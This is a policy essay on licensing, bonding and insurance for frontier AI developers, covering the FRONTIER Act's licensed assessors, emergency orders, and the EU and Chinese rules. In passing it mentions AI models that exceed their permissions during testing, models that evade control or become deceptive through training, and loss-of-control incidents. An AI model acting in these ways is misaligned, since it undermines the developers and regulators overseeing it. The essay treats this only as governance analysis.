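The minimum bonds are now much higher. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) puts them at $150,000 per lease, or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, and gives an average cleanup cost of $71,000 per well. But the statewide minimum does not rise with the number of wells, so it protects taxpayers well only when the operator is small.

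| Rule | Wells | Minimum bond | Cost to clean up every well | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1991 amounts | 10 | $25,000 | About $500,000 | 5% |
| Texas, 1991 amounts | 99 | $50,000 | About $5 million | 1% |
| Federal statewide bond, 2026 | 10 | $500,000 | $710,000 | 70% |
| Federal statewide bond, 2026 | 100 | $500,000 | $7.1 million | 7% |

Federal officials can demand a larger bond from an operator with a record of violations or unusually high expected costs. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well, and it recommends setting bonds by a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater. Utah and New Mexico have recently updated their requirements, according to Peltz's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

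A small bond can push a tiny company out of the market without protecting the public from a larger one. The premium is large compared with the income of a producer with $27,000 in annual sales, but complying with the same rule is a minor expense for a company with hundreds of wells.

Companies can also get rid of the duty by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies, and that owners are less likely to plug wells that have changed hands. A buyer that can't afford the cleanup may pay more for an old well than one that can, because it expects to avoid the bill. A regulator could refuse to approve a sale until the buyer posts full security, or could keep the seller responsible.

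### What carries over to AI

An AI license could copy the way Texas introduced its bond. The state made the bond a condition of a license that companies already had to renew, and an outside insurer judged each company's finances and record when setting its price. Lawmakers could also tie the required sum to an estimate of possible harm, updated every year, so that it would rise as models became more capable. This would avoid the mistake of writing a fixed dollar amount into law.

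But the Texas bond removed the right companies partly by luck, because the small producers least able to pay were also responsible for nearly all the abandoned wells. In frontier AI, the richest developers train the most capable models, so a test of ability to pay might exclude a cautious newcomer and admit a reckless large company. Each departure would also be a greater loss. Texas had thousands of producers, and others took over the good wells, but if one of five frontier developers left, the industry would lose a large part of its research and competition.

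The nearest equivalent to a double-walled tank might be a secure data center that makes a model harder to steal. An insurer could inspect it and offer a discount. Tank insurers had plenty of experience from which to judge how much a second wall was worth. The EPA estimates that about 6,300 new leaks occur in the United States each year. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes, so an insurer would have to guess the size of the discount. Developers might then buy whatever earned a discount, whether or not it made a disaster less likely.

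It would also be very hard to tell whether the policy was working. A simple before-and-after comparison needs roughly 350 accidents in the earlier period to detect a 20% drop reliably. Michigan passed that number quickly, but an industry that has one catastrophe every few decades never will. A regulator would have to rely on smaller events, such as stolen data, security breaches and models that exceed their permissions during testing. Developers could hide many of these if reporting them raised their premiums, whereas tank owners had little chance of hiding a leak for good because someone would eventually test the soil. An AI law would therefore need its own inspections and penalties for concealment.

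A bond would work best for duties whose cost is known in advance, as with dismantling a reactor. A developer that goes bankrupt might leave behind a dangerous model that somebody has to guard or delete, along with safety records that investigators may need. The regulator could estimate the cost of a few years of secure storage and require a bond for that amount before training begins. It should collect the bond from existing developers before any of them close, since the Texas rule did nothing about most of the wells that companies abandoned as they left the market.

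## Proposals to license AI developers

Between 2023 and 2025, several American researchers, senators and campaigners proposed licensing frontier AI developers. Their proposals focused much more on testing, security and penalties than on insurance or bonds. They disagreed about which activities and which companies should need a license.

### A license for each stage

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licenses for releasing models and possibly for training them, and noted that the government could license either the company or each activity. They cited experimental aircraft as one precedent for control during development. These aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions because test flights can hurt people before the aircraft go on sale. They also suggested that the government subsidize smaller developers' compliance costs.

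In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, proposed that licensing start with the data center, before a model is trained. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model there and a third to release it. The regulator could then check the data center's security before anything valuable was stored there.

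Smith also considered two simpler designs. A developer could get one license before starting development and keep it by meeting conditions at every stage. Or it could apply for a license only before release, and the regulator would then check how it had trained the model. The second design needs the fewest approvals, but a refusal comes too late if thieves copied the model during training.

Under any of these designs, Smith would have developers test a model at regular intervals during training, again before release, and continuously while people use it. Developers might also have to monitor users' requests and the model's answers for signs of danger.

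### The senators' framework and bill

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. They wanted an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A license holder would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue.

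Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is narrower. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without meeting these duties would owe at least $1 million a day.

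In the wording published by congress.wiki, the bill's ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has joined the program and supplied what the department asked for. A developer could apparently do both and still release a model with alarming test results. The bill is therefore closer to a disclosure duty with a heavy penalty than to a license, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as compulsory testing before release.

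The blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also points out that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers and no new money, but still expects the program to grow into active regulation. The bill had not become law when AGORA archived its text in February 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

The fine would total at least $365 million for a year of violations. Like a regulatory fee, it could reach a judgment-proof company. But it would only penalize developers for staying out of the program, and those that joined would pay nothing extra for a more dangerous model.

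### The Center for AI Policy's model acts

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, produced a much more detailed plan. Its *Release* (2024) announced a model bill, for lawmakers to adapt, that combined permits with new liability rules and emergency powers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

Developers would initially have had no duties for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Above that level, they would have had to register their training plans and test the model every month. If it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, they would have had to stop training and report it. The model would then have counted as "high-concern", and its developer would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and release.

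A substantial change to the model would have required a new application. Makers of specialized systems, such as weather forecasting tools, could have used a form shorter than two pages. Panels of three judges, advised by private technical experts, would have had 60 days to decide.

The new agency could have charged application fees and required insurance as a condition of a permit. Applicants would also have earned credit for a good plan to obtain liability insurance. The proposal did not state fee amounts, and it left the agency to decide how much insurance to require. The amount matters because a small policy would do little to make a developer more careful about a catastrophe.

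Insurance pays only what a developer legally owes, so the bill would also have expanded liability. Developers would have faced strict liability, with a few exceptions. Liability would also have been joint, so a victim could have collected the full damages from any responsible company. A developer could not have avoided liability by showing that it had published the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the model's behavior.

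The criminal penalties were less consistent. A developer that trained a model after the agency refused a permit could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years, but one that used or improved a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would have faced at most one year. Mowshowitz objected that this could encourage developers not to apply.

The Center for AI Policy (2025) later proposed a simpler version that would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and makers of AI with narrow uses. Larger developers would hire independent auditors to certify their safeguards. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The act would also set a standard of care for lawsuits over damage caused by AI.

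| Proposal | What would need permission | Financial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Release, and possibly training | Fines for breaking safety rules; subsidies for small developers; no insurance or bond in the licensing plan |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | No insurance, bond or fee |
| Smith, 2024 | Data centers, training and release | No insurance, bond, fee or fine |
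| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Hardware, training, possession of weights, and release | Fees of unstated size; insurance if the agency requires it |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Release | The announcement lists no insurance, bond or fee |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Nothing, but release depends on joining the testing program | Fine of at least $1 million a day |

### Computing power, dangerous abilities or company size

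A licensing law has to define who must apply. Lawmakers have often used the amount of computation used to train a model, since it is a rough guide to the model's ability and a developer can estimate it in advance. But the thresholds vary widely. The Center's 2024 bill started at 10²⁴ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used 10²⁶ and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover.

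*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training computation is becoming a worse guide to a model's capabilities. Soon after the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time per question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, yet OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less than 10²⁶ operations.

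Counting the operations is also difficult. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, a law must specify whether the repeated work counts. It must also specify whether to include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or an earlier model's work in discovering a better training method. Different states could set different rules, and developers could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

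A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. That is closer to what the public cares about, but experts disagree about how to measure those abilities, which may appear only during training. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them, because finding one would make the law apply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large companies. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI with banking, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. Rules for a large AI developer could cover its hiring, security and internal use of models, and officials would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

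The invented cases below show what each test would catch.

| Case | More than 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous ability | Company spends over $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer trains a small but very capable model | Missed | Caught if someone runs the right test | Caught |
| A startup trains a very large model for $300 million | Caught | Caught if someone runs the right test | Missed |
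| A small firm spends $5 million adding biological data to a published model | Missed | Caught if someone runs the right test | Missed |
| An employee of a large developer sells its secret training methods | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Companies might try to avoid the spending test by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot, because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They see a more serious problem if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, because rules for large companies would then not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good answer. They also consider combined tests, such as one that would cover all the activities of any company that has trained at least one very large model.

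A spending test also works poorly for a financial requirement because it exempts small companies, which are the most likely to be judgment-proof (unable to pay damages). A law could use company size to decide who needs a full license and a separate test to decide who needs insurance. An insurer might then examine a small firm even if the licensing agency never did.

### The European Union and China

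The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without requiring developers to get a license or wait for approval before selling them. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

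The Commission's powers apply later in the process. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able since August 2026 to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million even if it had harmed no one. The Act does not require these developers to carry insurance or post a bond.

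Since the Commission approves nothing in advance, it depends heavily on what developers tell it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use, and not for models. A developer could therefore be unsure whether it must report a dangerous event during testing, before the model is part of any product.

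China's rules are closer to a release license. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The process is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept their registration before they launch.

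Much of the assessment concerns what the model will write. Under a 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, companies are to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, many of them politically sensitive. That gives officials a clear standard, but a model could meet it and still help a skilled hacker. The measures also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public, so the measures would not stop a dangerous training run or secret internal use. Like the European law, they do not require insurance or a bond.

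### Large firms, open models and foreign rivals

Critics worry that licensing would protect the companies it is supposed to control. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would leave the market to a few firms. They considered this dangerous because a flaw in one dominant model would affect every product built on it.

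Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, gave Anderljung and colleagues comments on their paper and later replied to it publicly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He feared that if ordinary people could not obtain the strongest models, the officials and staff of licensed companies who still had them would hold a great deal of power.

Supporters of licensing usually answer the first worry by exempting small companies, as the Center's 2025 act would. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have had Congress declare that new AI requirements should not keep out new entrants. But a startup loses its exemption when it grows large enough to challenge the leaders, and the regulator's discretion can then matter more than the paperwork. Mowshowitz, who broadly supported the Center's 2024 bill, disliked a clause letting the agency consider an applicant's reputation, because officials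 could use it to shut out newcomers or companies they disliked. Exemptions also do little to address Howard's objection, since license holders would still control the strongest models.

Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can be even more burdensome than rules on development. Under a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an assessment of the platform's algorithm. They add that a business using a model can rarely tell whether training has made it deceptive, so the developer is better placed to find and fix the problem.

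Open models are harder to license. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that training costs would keep falling, so a government would need intrusive surveillance to keep powerful models from spreading. The Center's 2024 bill required developers to have plans to trace a model's use, limit where people could use it, and monitor it or shut it down. Nobody can do these things reliably once the weights are public. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model would fail five of the bill's eight release criteria. Officials were not to reject open models automatically, but he concluded that the criteria amounted to a ban on high-concern ones.

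Licensing could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability, giving governments time to strengthen their defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather work on the defenses directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want heavy spending on defenses if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they think the most advanced developers will create distinctive risks that need their own rules. Part of the disagreement is whether a delay of uncertain length justifies the drawbacks of licensing.

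Foreign developers raise a similar problem. Europe and China apply their rules to foreign companies that serve their markets, but neither can use a license to stop a company from training a model abroad. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an agreement between the United States and China that would require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that this is in tension with his other proposals, which include restricting China's supply of chips. Such an agreement would weaken the objection considerably, but it is still only a proposal.

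### Immature tests and scarce expertise

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) questions whether governments have the technical tools and staff to make licensing work. A regulator with poor tests could approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one, and its approval might make customers less cautious. Smith supports licensing but accepts much of this criticism. He wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, and that even leading developers found new abilities in their models after release.

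The objection is strongest against a release license that depends on a test result. A training license could begin with conditions that inspectors already know how to check, such as protection against theft, and add tests as testing improves. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also let officials learn before they regulate, since the Department of Energy would run tests and send Congress a recommendation for federal oversight every year.

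Better tests will not help much if the agency can't hire people who understand them. Smith suggested placing a licensing body in the Department of Commerce, which has experience with controls on advanced chips, or in the Department of Energy, which has its own laboratories and supercomputers. The Center's 2024 bill would have let the new agency hire faster and pay 150% of the usual base salary in many posts. But it would have kept people out of senior jobs if they had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. This would reduce the industry's influence but exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models.

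The Center's 2025 act relies on private auditors instead. They could pay competitive salaries but would depend on developers for business. A 2026 House bill described by Representative Trahan's office (2026) would also license the auditors. The government would then need fewer specialists, but still enough to recognize a bad audit.

### Unwritten approvals in 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favors regulation, reports that the Trump administration now regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it hasn't specified. Much of the early debate had assumed that American developers could release whatever they liked until Congress passed a law. The group also reports that three states have passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation.

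If the report about blocked releases is right, officials already decide which models reach the public, so the claim that licensing would end a free market in frontier models is now much weaker. The worry about favoritism is now stronger, because a company can't prove that it met an unpublished standard. The companies' support for federal legislation is consistent with the fear that large firms will shape the rules in their own favor, but firms that sincerely wanted safety rules might also publish such plans.

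An official can stop a release without being able to judge the model, so the blocked releases do not show that the government has acquired the expertise critics said it lacked. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the Center's 2024 bill as an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a government ban imposed before anyone has done harm. Informal blocking is open to the same complaint, and it gives the company fewer protections than the bill would have. Under the bill, a developer that lost before the judges could have appealed to a board and then to the courts.

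## The FRONTIER Act and the plan to license auditors

When federal officials informally decide which AI models a company may release, they are in effect running a licensing system without published criteria. But President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 tells agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement, in which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. If officials block releases anyway, as Americans for Responsible Innovation reports, they have no formal permit to which they could attach an insurance requirement.

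The most developed attempt to write rules is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would license private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), rather than developers, and require the largest developers to hire one.

### Three tiers of developers

The bill covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. The company's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counted together with those of its affiliates.

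| Tier | Finances over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an auditor each year to check compliance with the plan; report regularly on risks from internal use |
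| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data would probably count, though it would not under the launch rules. It is less clear whether a bank's lost business would count.

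Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act has no such general exception, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach.

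The financial thresholds leave a gap because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests. A startup that earned $20 million and spent $12 billion over three years on a model it used only internally would not count even as a large developer. It would have to report critical incidents but would not need a risk plan, auditor or IVO. It might also be judgment-proof.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to them.

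The registration rule is only partly like a license. A large developer needs a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but to register it only has to pay a fee and supply its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration because a model is unsafe.

### How an IVO gets and loses its license

The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. The IVO has the harder job of deciding whether the plan is adequate.

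To get a license, an IVO would submit its testing methods, its procedure for recommending fixes, the qualifications of its staff, and its strategy for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the IVO is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's protection against theft is too weak. It sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. The IVO repeats the assessment at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturns an earlier finding.

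The developer could still leave the weakness in place. The bill sets fines for denying an IVO access, missing a report or misleading the government, but not for failing an assessment or rejecting a recommended fix. If the IVO thinks the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For less urgent problems, the government would rely mostly on publicity, or on any minimum requirements it had set for developers' plans. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has championed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for stronger powers to make companies fix problems early.

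The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan, if it loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. Once the first available IVO was licensed, developers that were already very large would have a year to hire one. If that license were issued a year after the bill became law, the duty would begin two years after the bill became law.

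### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

IVOs would judge whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

The invented firm from earlier sections shows a weakness in this standard. Its project has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. Suppose the model would also bring society $10 billion of benefits. The expected harm without the precaution is $1 billion, far less than the benefits, so the model easily passes, even though the precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm. An IVO might still recommend the precaution, but the standard would not require it.

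The standard also gets looser as models become more useful. A model expected to bring $60 billion of benefits could pass with a 50% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A stricter version would also require the developer to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Courts often apply a similar test when deciding whether someone was negligent.

There is good reason to count benefits, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk could stop almost all frontier development, and a regulator that ignored benefits would have little reason to avoid needless delay. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but both usually fall on the same patients, which is not the case with AI.

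The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count, how to compare deaths with economic gains, or how to treat a probability that nobody can estimate well. Developers know the most about their models' likely benefits and have a reason to exaggerate them. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by requiring every assessment to state its estimates, as Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula does for drug trials.

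### Emergency orders and direct government review

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time.

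The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Courts could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but they could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one.

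The scope of this emergency power depends on a circular definition. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is only a material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of killing more than 50 people poses a "present" risk. On that reading, the power would cover even models that an IVO had approved because of their benefits. A court might instead require signs that a disaster was close.

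These orders would give developers much more protection than informal blocking does. The Secretary would have to state in writing the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, tell Congress within three days, and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over restrictions imposed by other means. But officials could still cite another reason for a restriction, and a company that depends on government contracts might comply with an informal request rather than sue.

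Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review models itself. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

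This comes closer to a release license than the FRONTIER Act does. But a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, as drug companies could under the 1938 law. The rule protects developers from endless delay, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances. An IVO without access to secret information about weapons might underestimate how much a model could help someone build one.

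A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal goes much further. It would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. That would give elected politicians control over entry into the market and many opportunities to favor particular firms.

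### Fines and fees, but no insurance

The FRONTIER Act does not require developers or IVOs to carry insurance, post a bond or prove in any other way that they can pay for harm. Its only fee funds the register of large developers. Congress would have to find other money for licensing IVOs and reviewing incident reports.

| Violation | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a model without registering | $10,000 a day |
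| Breaking the reporting or IVO rules | $1 million per violation per day |
| Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined about 0.7% of that revenue for breaking one reporting rule for a year. Willfully defying an emergency order could also bring up to ten years in prison, which may worry executives at a rich company more than a fine.

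IVOs would have even less money at stake. The bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack therefore couldn't sue an IVO for carelessly missing the danger. Victims who could sue would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's rules could not be guilty of it.

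Some protection is understandable, since few small firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill could have capped an IVO's liability at an insurable amount, as Congress did for nuclear plants, instead of removing nearly all of the liability. Developers get no such immunity, and the bill leaves general state liability law in place, so victims could still sue developers.

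### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. They might also be able to require developers to carry insurance, since this provision doesn't mention insurance. A state law that required developers to let insurers inspect their models would be easier to challenge, because it would look like an auditing rule.

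The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt laws that states have already passed. The California and New York laws require safety disclosures and incident reports. Illinois has also become the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

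A June draft from the same sponsors would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's auditing and disclosure rules would have expired at the same time. The July bill restricts states in fewer areas but has no end date. If federal oversight proved weak, states could not fill the gap until Congress changed the law.

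The July bill also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Employees could report an incident confidentially, but the bill would not protect them if their employer found out and fired them. This could weaken an IVO's assessments, which depend partly on what employees will tell it. Supporters of regulation commonly preferred the July bill to the draft but wanted more, as ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) illustrates.

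After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). That month Obernolte told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December.

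The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which changed the negotiations. On November 19, Trahan outlined a new version that would preserve stricter state laws and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The power to order corrections would fill the gap that Fathom identified. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

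The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump will still be able to veto bills, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an assessor. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating large AI companies, has argued for a version of private oversight that Fathom turned into model legislation. California's SB 813 instead offered developers a reward for taking part. A private organization accredited by the state attorney general would set standards, and developers that met them would gain protection from liability lawsuits.

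Reports conflict on whether SB 813 became law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in July 2026 that it had failed that session, but Gizmodo reported in September that the governor had signed it. Weil's essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), also describes a Connecticut pilot program in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

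| Plan | Who checks the developer | What a good result brings |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO that the developer hires | No protection from lawsuits |
| SB 813 | A private organization accredited by California | A shield against liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | One of up to five state-approved IVOs | Some help in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor | Evidence that the developer is following its safeguards |
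| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Permission to release the model |

Suppose certification required the $300 million precaution and shielded firms from all liability. The invented firm, which has $20 billion in assets, expects to lose $200 million to lawsuits if it doesn't take the precaution. It would decline certification, because it would spend $300 million to save $200 million. A firm with more than $30 billion in assets would accept, which is the same threshold as under a negligence rule. A voluntary shield therefore appeals least to firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause.

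With the shield, a developer would know before an accident what it had to do, instead of learning it from a court years later under a negligence rule. But the result depends on the quality of the standard. If the IVO overlooked the $300 million precaution, a certified firm would have no financial reason to take it. Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk by any worthwhile means with a narrow incentive to earn the certificate. Connecticut's weaker protection preserves more of the broad incentive but gives developers less reason to seek certification.

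### Assessors chosen and paid by developers

Under all the IVO plans, developers would typically choose and pay their own assessors. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies discredited after the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities could shop for the best rating, which gave agencies a reason to be lenient. Competition among IVOs could reward leniency in the same way, although it is meant to improve their methods. Boeing employees faced a similar conflict of interest when they certified parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA.

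Supporters reply that the government can ban conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of lenient IVOs, and the FRONTIER Act includes both remedies. But conflict rules work best against ties such as share ownership or a second consulting contract. They can't remove an IVO's incentive to keep a client that is free to leave.

Whether revocation would work depends on how many clients an IVO has and how likely the regulator is to catch a lenient report. Suppose an IVO has five equally valuable clients, and one will leave if it receives a bad report. An honest report would cost the IVO a fifth of its business, while a lenient one could make it lose all of it. If the IVO cares only about money, it will be honest only when the chance of losing its license is above 20%. With two clients, that chance would have to be above 50%. Because there are so few American companies at the frontier, many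 IVOs could be in that position.

The regulator may not often catch a lenient IVO, because a model with poor safeguards could operate for years without causing a catastrophe. Weil adds that officials would need enough expertise to question the IVO's technical judgments, and that if they had it, there would be less reason to hire private assessors. The second point goes a little too far, because an agency could recheck a sample of reports with far fewer experts than it would need to assess every developer itself.

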